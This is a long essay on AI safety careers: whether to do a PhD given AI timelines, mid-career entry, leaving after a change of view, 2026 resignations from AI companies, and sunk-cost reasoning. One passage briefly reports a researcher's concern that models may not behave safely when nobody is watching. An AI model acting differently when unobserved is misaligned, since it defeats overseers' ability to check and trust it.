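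Whether a five-year PhD is worthwhile depends heavily on how much useful work the student does during it. The table shows how many times as productive the PhD has to make someone for it to be as valuable as spending those years in a job, assuming AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving.

| Median arrival | No useful work during the PhD | Half as much useful work as in a job |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.7 | 3.3 |
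| 5 years | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 years | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Dates therefore matter more than Lawsen's title suggests. When the median moves from 12 years to 5, the PhD needs a large advantage instead of a small one. One reader similarly said that shorter timelines should raise the standard of personal fit for a PhD. Another argued that the field was growing so fast that an extra year of work then could be worth three to ten times as much as one ten years later. Lawsen replied that people working shortly before AGI will know much better what it looks like, and that research leads may become more useful as juniors join and need direction. He added that it is easier to leave a PhD than to get into one.

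The case for a PhD is strongest for people who want to lead research. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, defines a research lead as someone who generates and selects research ideas and decides how to respond to the results. Learning to do this usually takes about five years. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell within a meeting whether it is promising, so the student gets useful feedback every week. Independent researchers usually lack such a supervisor, and engineers at companies and nonprofits mostly carry out other people's ideas.

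Gleave and colleagues don't recommend a PhD for most roles in the field. People learn engineering faster on a good team, and a PhD does little for someone going into operations or communications. They consider a PhD unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better if it is ten years away, since that leaves about five years to work as a research lead. In the comments on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, one reader said nobody should wait five years when AI might arrive in one. Another answered that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible world, and that tripling its quality could be worth halving the time spent on it. That is right with a ten-year horizon, since five years at triple quality are worth 15 ordinary years, more than the ten available without a PhD. With a six-year horizon, the student would get one year at triple quality,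 worth three ordinary years instead of six.

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, written by someone who left a German programme, describes much worse training. It says that PhDs take three to seven years, most papers change nothing outside academia, and students have little computing power and no access to AI companies' unreleased models. A student may see their supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert in the student's subject. The piece also points out that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study what happens inside AI models, have no graduate degrees.

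The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both warn about damage to students' mental health, treat the quality of the supervisor as central, and recommend a PhD for learning to judge research ideas. The critic also identifies an advantage that the supporters don't mention, which is that taking a PhD place may add a whole safety researcher to the field. A university might otherwise give the place to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation that rejects one applicant will usually hire another who cares about it.

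Neither side can say how much a PhD improves researchers, because good students may have become good researchers anyway. Gleave conceded this possibility when a critic said that many PhDs teach bad methods and reward obscure writing. He still thought PhDs reliably taught basic habits, such as repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty, that he often found missing from safety research by people without that training.

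Applying to a PhD doesn't commit anyone to starting one. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in November 2024, noted that people who applied then would start around September 2025, while those who missed the round would have to wait until September 2026. On the same calendar, someone applying this winter would start in autumn 2027 and finish a five-year programme in 2032. If the median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI is 12 years away, there is about a 28% chance that it arrives before they finish. If the median is 5 years, the chance is about 55%, and the applicant would need an unusually good supervisor or a project that was useful from the first year for the PhD to be worthwhile.

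### Students

Even a first degree can seem too long to undergraduates. *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI* is by a student who expected to graduate in 2028, calculated that they couldn't have a PhD before 2031, and was considering dropping out. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, did leave. She told Forbes she was worried that AGI would kill her before she could graduate, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and doesn't plan to return to MIT.

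Blair's choice is easier to defend than dropping out in general, because she had a job in the field to go to. A student who leaves without one gives up a credential and may spend the time saved on applications. Todd usually advises young people to focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives somewhat later, since they have so much room to improve. He adds that the case for urgency is still much stronger than it was ten years ago.

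### People with experience

Short training is often enough for mid-career professionals, because they already have most of the skills they need. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several leaders thought one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship could be enough for roles outside technical research. One to three years of policy experience was also enough for many policy roles. Three months of study might therefore multiply an accountant's or a manager's value to the field several times, and the payback rule strongly favours it under almost any forecast of when advanced AI arrives.

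Senior officials may not even need the course before starting. They already have authority and contacts, and ten more years would probably add little, so Todd thinks people this established can focus on the fastest scenario. They often lack knowledge of AI, but advisers can supply that in weeks. A technical researcher would take far longer to gain an official's influence.

Getting hired can take longer than learning about AI. In 2026, two researchers interviewed 18 professionals who were trying to move into the field, along with seven organisation leaders and recruiters. The professionals came from areas such as government, healthcare and consulting, and had about 15 years of experience on average. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Organisations had trouble hiring too. One received 670 applications for a single role, and some candidates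 couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs.

Seven of the professionals eventually felt they couldn't keep trying. Five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that tested how well candidates knew the AI safety community's events and programmes more than how well they could do the job. A reader with more than 20 years in public health said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for the field, although her work had often meant responding to new problems with little information.

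An earlier set of eight interviews with senior staff at AI safety organisations found that personal connections were the most reliable way into operations and management roles. But one organisation hired a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety and who learned enough within weeks to make a large difference. Neither set of interviews used a random sample. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after reading the earlier article about hiring problems, so people who got jobs easily are probably missing.

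*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships are poorly designed for established people, who must leave a job and take a large pay cut for about three months with no promise of work afterwards. It proposes that organisers look for people with strong records, invite them to a weekend workshop and then help them find grants and jobs. One such event, Praxis, invited champion debaters. A sceptical commenter thought some difficulty was useful because it filtered for commitment, but accepted that family obligations could also stop committed people.

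A weekend may also be too short for people who are new to the subject. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes about 11 calls that were expected to be advice for professionals who were already convinced, but many of the callers needed an introduction to the field first. Location matters too. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel* surveyed 37 current and aspiring AI safety workers in Australia and New Zealand, who rated the lack of well-paid local jobs as a slightly bigger obstacle than the lack of mentors.

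The lead time for a career move includes the time spent looking for work. If the median estimate for AI's arrival is 5 years away, there is about a 12% chance that it arrives before someone can finish a three-month course and an eight-month hiring process. Someone who studies and applies while keeping their present job faces the same delay, but they still earn a salary and do whatever good that job does. Publishing a small piece of relevant work can also shorten the wait. Barnes says employers strongly recommended this because it shows them what an applicant can do.

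## Staying, changing role or leaving after a change of view

Someone may decide that AI risk is less urgent than they thought for several reasons, only some of which are good reasons to leave the field. They may now expect advanced AI to arrive later, or think it less likely to cause a catastrophe. They may doubt that more work would help, or that they are the right person to do it. Or they may no longer be convinced by the moral argument that made the problem seem so important.

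### What each change of view implies

A later expected date for advanced AI is, by itself, usually a reason to do different work on the same problem. Suppose someone's median estimate moves from the end of 2030 to the end of 2045, and they assume a constant yearly chance of arrival. The chance of finishing a one-year project before advanced AI arrives rises only from 84% to 96%, but for a ten-year project it rises from 18% to 69%, so they should reconsider slow projects they had ruled out. They could also spend two or three years in another job and lose little, though they might return to a more crowded field.

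A much lower probability of catastrophe is a stronger reason to leave, because it reduces the value of nearly everything the field does. If the risk is 1% instead of 20%, a programme that removes a fixed share of the risk does a twentieth as much good. Lower tractability has the same effect, but someone who has become pessimistic about progress should check whether they doubt the whole field or only one method. A person who thinks researchers will never understand how AI models work internally can still work on regulation.

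A person may also come to expect advanced AI sooner, which favours quicker work. A higher probability of catastrophe makes the work more valuable, but perhaps only up to a point. If effort improves the odds of survival by a fixed proportion, as in the dialogue about the computer security expert, it raises the probability of survival most when the odds are even.

| Chance of catastrophe | Percentage points gained by improving the odds of survival by 1% |
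|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

On this assumption, someone whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 90% should value the work about as much as before, and someone whose estimate rises from 50% to 99% should value it about a twenty-fifth as much. The assumption fits a danger that humanity escapes only if several things all go right, since ensuring that one goes right does little good if the others will probably fail. If a single flaw causes nearly all the danger and a person's work might fix it, the work keeps gaining value as the danger grows.

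One commenter on LessWrong thinks some of the best-known pessimists have views so gloomy that they leave no reason to work on AI safety. In the commenter's view, people who do this work have to assume, among other things, that they can test their ideas and learn from the results before it is too late. The commenter thinks anyone who rejects that assumption should do something else worthwhile. But someone who thinks nobody can make advanced AI safe could still try to stop companies from building it.

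A person's contribution can shrink while the problem stays just as serious. AI may now be able to do their job, better-qualified people may have joined the field, or nobody may want to hire them. These are reasons to look for a different role in the field, and reasons to leave only if no other role there would let them contribute much.

Changes in moral view can matter less than people expect. Someone who stops giving any weight to future generations no longer counts most of what was at stake on their old view, but a catastrophe would still kill eight billion people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Few people can be confident of having even that much effect, so work on malaria or animal welfare comes much closer in value to work on AI risk.

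### Comparing the job with the alternatives

Someone whose view has changed needs to know whether their job is still better than the best alternative, and they can't tell that from the change in their job's value alone. Suppose someone used to value their safety job at 100 and now values it at 20. If they value the best job open to them elsewhere at 5, they should stay. Someone else may decide that advanced AI is closer than they thought, and so raise the value they place on their job from 20 to 40 and on another safety job from 15 to 80. They should move, even though they value their present job more than before.

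The alternatives also need new estimates. Saving a young child from malaria might normally give the child another 60 years of life. Someone whose median estimate is that advanced AI will arrive in five years, and who is 95% sure it will kill everyone when it does, would expect the child to gain only about 10 years. On that view, preventing the death does about a sixth as much good as before, but relieving someone's pain this year does just as much.

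Whether to leave also depends on who would take over. Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company does 10 units of good a year, and the company would replace them with someone who does 7. The researcher then adds 3 units a year by staying. If they would do 5 at a nonprofit that can't otherwise fill the post, moving would do more good, provided the gain of 2 units a year outweighs what they lose by switching.

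### Doubts about whether the work does any good

Some people leave AI safety, or consider leaving, because they no longer know whether preventing extinction is good. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer whom commenters call Johan, describes reaching this point after two years of working only on AI safety.

Johan's first reason is that nobody can foresee the long-run consequences of their actions, a problem philosophers call complex cluelessness. Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars to OpenAI in its early years, and may have raised the risk of extinction by doing so. Saving humanity could also allow it to spread factory farming to other planets. The second reason is uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Standard utilitarians weigh happiness against suffering, but negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering,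 and might prefer no future to a vast one in which many beings suffer.

Johan's solution is worldview diversification, which means dividing time and money among several causes and moral views according to how likely each view is to be right and how much is at stake if it is. The post quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who argues that even if one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, diminishing returns can make it a mistake to put everything into that one. With logarithmic returns, the best split would give that worldview 36% of the money and each of the others 7%.

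This is sensible advice for a large funder. One commenter objected that it doesn't apply to individuals, because one person's work is too small a part of any cause to run into diminishing returns. A community can diversify while each of its members specialises. Another commenter answered that Johan's deeper worry was that people can't calculate the expected value of this work at all.

That defence is open to the main objection to the post. A commenter noticed that Johan switches between thinking AI safety work is slightly more likely to do good than harm, and having no idea which is more likely. Only the first view would justify giving AI safety some share of a diversified portfolio, because someone with no idea has no more reason to support the cause than to support its opposite. Johan replied that "no idea" was the more accurate description, and later concluded that AI safety should get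 no weight in the portfolio, which is very different from the post's original advice.

Johan hoped to avoid this uncertainty by choosing work with more immediate effects, such as caring for family or local animals. But he admitted that even helping a child who has fallen off a skateboard could have terrible consequences decades later. If every cause is equally uncertain, uncertainty is not a reason to leave AI safety for another cause.

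Another reader used a reversal test to argue that if reducing the risk of extinction has enormous effects, good or bad, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if doing nothing were the best choice. That may be right, but it doesn't show whether reducing the risk is better or worse than doing nothing.

A commenter gave a better reply, pointing out that preventing extinction would save the people alive today and the next few generations, which is good on a wide range of moral views. Someone can compare that benefit with reducing poverty or helping animals without predicting the next million years. They would still have to show that their own project reduces the risk, and Johan's OpenAI example is a fair warning that it might not. The commenter also suggested that people who are unsure could build up skills and money to use when they know more, as long as this was unlikely to backfire.

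### Donating, changing cause and working part-time

Johan thinks that earning to give (taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income) suits people who are very unsure which cause is best, because they can redirect their donations as soon as their views change. But someone who expects advanced AI soon and doesn't yet have a well-paid job will have little to give in time, and people can become less committed to giving as they get richer. Johan also suggests that once AI can do most intellectual work, money to pay for AI may achieve more than another person's labour, but concedes that money might not buy much influence by then.

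The case for donating to AI safety is weaker than it was, because funding has grown much faster than staff. Someone who gives $50,000 a year adds less than 0.003% to the roughly $1.85 billion that funders expected to spend in 2026. A new full-time worker adds about 0.07% to the number of people in the field, around 25 times as much. The comparison is crude, since a small donor may find good projects that the large funders miss. Still, earning to give now looks best for people who have decided that another cause needs the money more, or who earn a great deal and couldn't get a useful job in the field.

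Moving to another cause makes most sense when someone has greatly lowered their estimate of the probability of catastrophe or of how much anyone can do about it. How hard the move is depends heavily on the person's skills. An operations manager could be useful to a pandemic-preparedness group within weeks, while a researcher who has specialised in the inner workings of AI models might need years to become as good at anything else.

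Johan also considers working on effective altruism as a whole, for example by researching which causes deserve priority or by recruiting people who will work on several of them. This avoids betting on one cause but gives less control over where the effort goes. AI may take over the research sooner than the recruiting.

Part-time work suits people who haven't made up their minds. A lawyer who spends one day a week commenting on draft AI regulation keeps up with the subject and the people in it, so returning full-time would be easier. Part-time work is a poor fit for jobs such as supervising a research team. If someone still thinks the problem is worth working on but has lost confidence in their method or employer, the obvious first step is to change that method or employer.

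### An unsuccessful move into AI policy

In 2026 a former software developer in Canada published a postmortem of a failed attempt to move into AI policy. The writer had been worried about AI since OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. By 2023 they were burnt out from programming and began a master's degree that many Canadian policy staff had taken, hoping to help AI researchers and policymakers understand each other. They won scholarships, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, sent a senior official regular summaries of safety research and completed a government internship. They then applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, and to every organisation they could find with vacancies and a connection to the International AI Safety Report. None of these applications led to an interview, and they gave up a year after the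 internship ended.

The writer had learned that they probably couldn't get the jobs they wanted, though their forecast and their view of the risk hadn't changed. They think there were few such jobs, that they had too little policy experience, and that their plan required employers to recognise a problem most hadn't noticed. Researchers and officials had kept telling them they sounded well qualified, but this turned out to be a poor guide to whether anyone would hire them.

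If each application has a 20% chance of leading to an interview, thirty in a row will all fail only about once in 800 times. If each has a 5% chance, this happens about one time in five. Thirty failures are therefore strong evidence that someone isn't a leading candidate for that kind of job, but weak evidence about other kinds. This writer had five years' experience as a developer, which a safety organisation might have wanted, but they had good reasons not to return to programming. They don't expect to regret the attempt, and think many people will have to try and fail for some to succeed. They advise anyone considering a similar move to look for a survey of many such attempts, because theirs is only one.

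### Why people left AI companies in 2026

The best-known departures of 2026 had little to do with expecting advanced AI later or thinking the risk was lower. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team at Anthropic working on safeguards, resigned on 9 February. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026), he wrote in his letter that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not only from AI, and that he and the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he gave few details and hoped to study for a degree in poetry. Judging by the letter, he seems to have left because of his values and how he wanted to live.

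Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, complained that they cared more about beating each other than about safety. He objected to the race itself, and told Axios that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

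Coxon thought the danger was great and near, but so did some people who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

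Coxon tried smaller changes before leaving the AI industry. He moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and a week before resigning he switched from training models to safety research, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. A week is too short to test a new role, but he may already have decided that no role at the company would be acceptable.

Coxon's resignation probably reduced the risk more than another year of training models would have. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* recounts that more than 100 million people saw his posts, and that within days the heads of rival companies agreed that AI development should slow down. Few people who resign can expect that much influence. Sharma's letter had made headlines seven months earlier without a comparable effect, and Coxon's came after a summer of alarming incidents.

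David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left a few weeks later and acknowledged that such resignations had become a cliché. He blamed the company's culture. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he objected to releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared. He wanted the kind of care engineers take in aviation and nuclear power. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he also said that before companies build much more capable models, new science is needed to ensure those models behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

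Joe Benton left Anthropic for similar reasons but kept working on the problem. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that AI agents smarter than any living person could exist within a couple of years, and that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He doubted that governments would restrain the companies as long as outsiders couldn't see inside them, so he was joining METR to work on independent assessment.

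### Bengio's appeal to company staff

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a general case for leaving in an open letter for Transformer on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected each company's claim that it must win because only it would use the technology responsibly. He also wrote that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue research he loved.

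Bengio was asking people to change employers and keep working on AI safety. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he said it and similar groups lack time and people. He therefore has an interest in recruiting the people he addressed, although that doesn't make his argument wrong. He also accepted that there are real reasons to stay, since company staff have far more information and resources than anyone outside.

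Anthropic argues that it should continue because slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, asks why a sudden leap in AI's abilities would be safer if it happened at Anthropic first. She also quotes the software executive Amjad Masad, who expects bottlenecks to hold AI back for years. If he is right, being first matters less, which weakens this reason to stay.

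The decision depends a good deal on the job. Someone who trains more capable models and comes to believe they are dangerous stops contributing to the danger by leaving, although the company will probably hire a replacement. A safety researcher who leaves may remove a safeguard. In the earlier example, the researcher added 3 units by staying, but that figure could be lower or even negative if their work also helps the company release dangerous models sooner.

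People who stay can still oppose what their employers are doing. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Some people with long experience of AI risk have also joined the companies. Joe Carlsmith, who led a team researching the subject at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was going to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

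### Three decisions

A person whose view has changed can start by writing down which belief changed and by how much. They then list their realistic options, including different work for the same employer, and estimate how valuable each would be on the new view, allowing for who would otherwise do the work. Finally, they subtract from each alternative what they would lose by switching to it, not counting the time they have already spent in the field, and move only if another option is still clearly better.

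Marta's median forecast for advanced AI has moved from the end of 2030 to the end of 2045. She tests AI models in one-year projects, each worth 10 if it finishes before advanced AI arrives. For the same effort, she could contribute to a ten-year research programme worth 20 if it finishes in time. On her old forecast the expected values were 8.4 and 3.5, and on the new one they are 9.6 and 13.9. If switching reduces the expected value by 2, the long programme is now the better choice. The best job she could get outside the field is worth 6, so she has no reason to leave. But if the field grows and other researchers would do much of the programme anyway, the value of her contribution could fall from 20 to below about 17, and she should then stay with the one-year projects.

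Kofi works on AI policy and has lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 0.5%. He valued his job at 40 under the old estimate, so it is worth 1 now that he thinks the risk is a fortieth as high. A job in pandemic preparedness would be worth 6, or 4 after subtracting what he would lose by moving, so he should take it if his 0.5% already allows for the possibility that his new view is wrong. If it doesn't, and he gives his old view a 10% chance of being right, the overall risk is 2.45% and his present job is worth 4.9, slightly more than the 4 he would get by moving. He could try pandemic preparedness one day a week while he works out how sure he is.

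Leila does alignment research, and her estimate of humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI has fallen from 50% to 2%. If her work improves the odds by a fixed proportion, it is now worth about a thirteenth as much. However, she thinks the chance would still be 50% if governments paused AI development for long enough to solve the problem. Making such a pause four percentage points more likely would therefore do as much good as doubling the odds of survival without one, so she should compare her job with campaigning for a pause before she thinks about leaving the field. If she is also sure that a pause is impossible, she would do more good by relieving suffering now, and could reasonably decide to spend more time with her family. But even a 10% chance that her old estimate was right would make her research more than twice as valuable as it would be if she were certain of the 2% figure.

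## What years already invested should count for

Eight years spent on AI safety are a sunk cost, meaning time, money or effort that a person cannot recover whatever they do next. Someone thinking of leaving the field may feel that they would be throwing those years away, but the standard advice, which Heath (1995) sets out, is to weigh only future costs against future benefits. Steele (1996) derives this advice from the idea that the cost of an action is what a person gives up by taking it. A person who resigns does not give up the past eight years, because those years are gone even if the person stays.

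Suppose staying would do 10 more units of good and leaving would do 12. Subtracting 8 from both for the years already spent gives 2 and 4, so leaving is still better by 2.

### What the years left behind

Tuition fees and the salary someone could have earned elsewhere are sunk costs, so they shouldn't affect the decision to change careers. The person's skills, contacts and reputation should, because they affect how much good that person can do next. So should the cost of retraining, which they haven't paid yet, and anything they have learned about themselves, such as whether they are good at research.

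Past work can also shorten the time needed to finish something. Suppose a five-year PhD makes someone 50% more productive, but only if they complete it. By the payback rule for training, the whole PhD needs ten years of later work to make up the time, but the final year alone needs only two. A student with one year left and four useful years after it should therefore finish, even though someone with nine useful years left should not start. The difficulty of the first four years doesn't affect this decision.

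Suppose, using invented numbers, that a specialist produces 3 units of good a year and then decides that their field is only half as valuable as they thought. Their work is now worth 1.5 a year. In a new field they would produce 0.5 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 2.5 each year after that.

| Useful years left | Total if they stay | Total if they leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
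| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 22 |

The specialist does more good by leaving the old field only if more than three useful years remain. A beginner who would learn both jobs at the same speed should choose the new field even with one year left, because the same work does twice as much good there. With two years left, the beginner should enter the new field and the specialist should stay in the old one, even if they agree about which field matters more.

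Existing skill counts for more when time is short, so expecting AI soon can be a reason not to change fields. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* lists short timelines combined with an established position among the reasons to remain in AI safety. The same reasoning applies to people in other fields. A malaria researcher who becomes convinced that advanced AI is two years away has a new reason to care about AI safety, but very little time to become good at it.

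People who doubt the urgency of AI safety because they now expect advanced AI in 2045 have plenty of time to retrain, unlike people who have lost faith in their own line of research but still expect advanced AI in two years.

The three-year threshold applies only to someone who knows when AI will arrive. If AI has the same chance of arriving every year, leaving is better if the median arrival date is more than about 1.4 years away, because AI may take much longer than the median and the gains from leaving would continue until it arrives. If the same work also loses 15% of its value each year as the field grows, the threshold rises to about 2.2 years. Forecasts that short are rare, so on these numbers most people should still leave. The case for staying is stronger for someone who is nearly certain that AI will arrive within three years, or who would retrain more slowly.

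If the specialist resigned and then spent a year looking for work in the new field, they would need five and a half useful years to come out ahead instead of three. They can avoid most of that loss by applying before they resign.

### How much skill is specific to an occupation

The illustration assumes that the specialist loses most of their productivity at first, but wage data suggest that many people lose much less. *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital* (Kambourov and Manovskii, 2009) found that five years in an occupation are associated with 12–20% higher wages, other things being equal. It also found that time with one employer or in one industry made little difference to wages once occupational experience was accounted for. An earlier version (Manovskii and Kambourov, 2004) used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households, and put the gain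 from ten years at 19% or more.

If wages are a fair guide to skill, people lose little by changing cause as long as they stay in the same occupation. A software engineer who moves from an AI safety nonprofit to a group that tracks pandemics would lose less than one who becomes a lobbyist.

Even the lobbyist's loss would be small compared with the one in the illustration. If experience in an occupation had raised someone's output by 20%, leaving that occupation would cut their output from 3 units to 2.5, rather than to 0.5 as in the illustration. They would do better from the first year in a field twice as valuable as the old one now seems.

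That figure isn't a reliable guide to a specialised research career, though. It is an average over many occupations, most of which take less training than alignment research. It also measures pay, which can be a poor guide to how much good someone does. Someone who can't get hired in a new occupation has no wage there to measure, and experienced professionals often struggle to get hired in AI safety. Still, anyone who assumes that leaving would mean starting from nothing should check that against the jobs they could realistically get.

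### Experiments on sunk costs

In the best-known field experiment on sunk costs, Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, sold season tickets for a university theatre in Ohio to the first 60 buyers at a randomly assigned price of $15, $13 or $8. They dropped six people who had come as couples, leaving 54. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those with a $2 discount and 3.29 for those with a $7 discount. All of them could see the same plays at no further charge, so the price they had paid should not have affected how often they went.

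The result is weaker than its fame suggests. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays, and price had no significant effect over the season as a whole. The early difference was significant only on a test that looked for an effect in the predicted direction. Oddly, a $7 discount also lowered attendance no more than a $2 discount did. If the effect was real, it had faded after about six months. It may not fade like that in a career, because people invest more time every month, whereas the theatregoers paid once.

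Arkes and Blumer found a much larger effect when they asked students to imagine running an airline company. The company could spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar couldn't detect, although a rival was already selling a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the money, compared with 10 of 60 when the company had not yet started. Other students put the plane's chance of financial success at an average of 41% if the company had already invested and 34% if it hadn't.

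That inflated estimate matters especially to researchers, who have to judge whether their own work will succeed, but it doesn't fully explain the sunk cost effect. In Arkes and Hutzel's *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, participants who were told the exact chance of success still favoured projects that had already cost money. Correcting someone's forecast may therefore not be enough to make them reconsider. However, these participants were students answering a question about an imaginary plane, with nothing at stake, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on people deciding whether to leave AI safety.

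Arkes and Blumer also concluded that studying economics doesn't help people ignore sunk costs, but their ski question is a poor test of this. They asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, a $100 trip and a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more. About a third chose the $100 trip, whether or not they had taken economics. When students in another version had won a free choice between the trips, 44 of 86 chose the more expensive one. These students had no sunk costs, so perhaps they took the higher price as a sign of quality.

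People can also make the opposite mistake by quitting too early. Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* describes experiments by Heath in which people gave up on projects because the total cost exceeded the value, even when finishing would have been better than stopping. In Doody's example, someone buys an old house to renovate and sell, the market falls, and they sell it unrenovated at a greater loss than if they had renovated it first. A researcher might likewise abandon a project planned for two years because it has already taken four, although three more months would complete it.

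### Levitt's coin tosses

If people give too much weight to past investment, those who finally leave should tend to be glad they did. Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested something close to this in *Heads or Tails* (2020). He set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin and report back after two and six months. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them about whether to quit a job.

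After six months, people who had quit were 1.9 points happier on a ten-point scale than people who hadn't. That doesn't show that quitting made them happier, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Levitt therefore compared everyone whose coin toss favoured quitting with everyone whose toss favoured staying, since chance alone determined who was in each group. He divided the difference in their happiness by the difference in the share who had quit, and estimated that quitting made people whose decision depended on the coin 5.2 points happier.

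A gain that large is hard to believe, and the estimate is very uncertain because the coin raised the share who quit by only 7 percentage points. A difference in average happiness of about 0.36 points therefore scales up to an estimated effect of 5.2 points. With the usual margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.7 to 9.7 points. After two months there was no clear effect. The six-month figures in Levitt's 2016 version of *Heads or Tails* include only 908 replies about quitting a job.

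Levitt describes his participants as highly unusual. They were mostly young, male, educated fans of his work, and they were willing to consider settling a major decision with a coin toss. The result is weak evidence that people who are torn about leaving a job are too cautious. It doesn't apply to someone who is fairly sure they should stay.

The study also measured happiness, not how much good people did. Six months into the new field, the specialist in the illustration would be producing a third as much as if they had stayed, however happy they were. But happiness still matters, because someone miserable in their job may not keep producing 3 units a year.

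### Whether the past can be a reason to continue

Some philosophers reject the rule that sunk costs should never count. Thomas Kelly argues in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that what people do now can change the significance of what happened earlier. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his example of someone who wants other people's sacrifices for a valuable goal not to have been in vain. Suppose a researcher worked for years on a safety method and died before finishing it. On Kelly's view, a friend could reasonably finish it partly so that those years contribute to something.

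Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) describes the idea as interesting but of uncertain practical importance. It adds that Kelly is mainly defending actions that people usually describe as honouring sunk costs, which may have other justifications. If the friend values redeeming the colleague's work, that is a future benefit of finishing it, which the standard rule already counts. The friend still has to ask how large the benefit is. With five useful years left, the specialist in the illustration would do 2 units less good by staying, so redeeming past work would have to be worth at least that much to justify staying. A colleague who spent years trying to prevent a catastrophe would probably rather see it prevented by another method than have their own work finished.

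Doody's defence is about reputation. Suppose someone buys a $100 opera ticket but, on the night, would rather stay at home. If they stay, they are plainly worse off than if they had never bought the ticket. If they go, they can tell a believable story in which everything went to plan. By contrast, someone who rents an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and gets clear skies feels no urge to wear it, because wearing it in the sunshine would not convince anyone that the rental was worthwhile. Doody concludes that people feel pressure to continue when continuing could hide that things turned out badly.

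Doody then argues that it is reasonable to want to hide this. People need others to choose them as partners and teammates, and others judge them partly by whether their plans work out. He suggests that, over time, people have come to care about a flattering life story for its own sake, much as they enjoy sweetness even in food without sugar. Someone who goes to the opera for this reason is satisfying a real desire, which is rational as long as nothing outweighs it.

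Doody himself raises the main objection. If unused opera tickets exploded, everyone who had bought one would be wise to go to the opera, but they would be going to avoid the explosion, not because of the money they had spent. Similarly, someone who stays in a field to protect their reputation is trying to avoid a future harm. A researcher who thinks funders will distrust them after a third change of field in four years should count that as a reason against leaving.

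Doody's argument is less persuasive when other people rely on the story. If a respected researcher privately concludes that a method has failed but keeps working on it to save face, students may follow and spend years on it too. For someone who wants to reduce the risk, that harm could easily outweigh the embarrassment of admitting a mistake.

Robert Nozick gave a different defence, which both Doody and Steele discuss. People who know they dislike wasting money can use that dislike to control themselves, for example by buying an expensive gym membership so that they feel obliged to exercise. A researcher who tends to give up too early could similarly promise a funder two years of work. Steele criticises the argument, largely because it shows that the habit of honouring sunk costs can be useful but not that money already spent is a reason to do anything.

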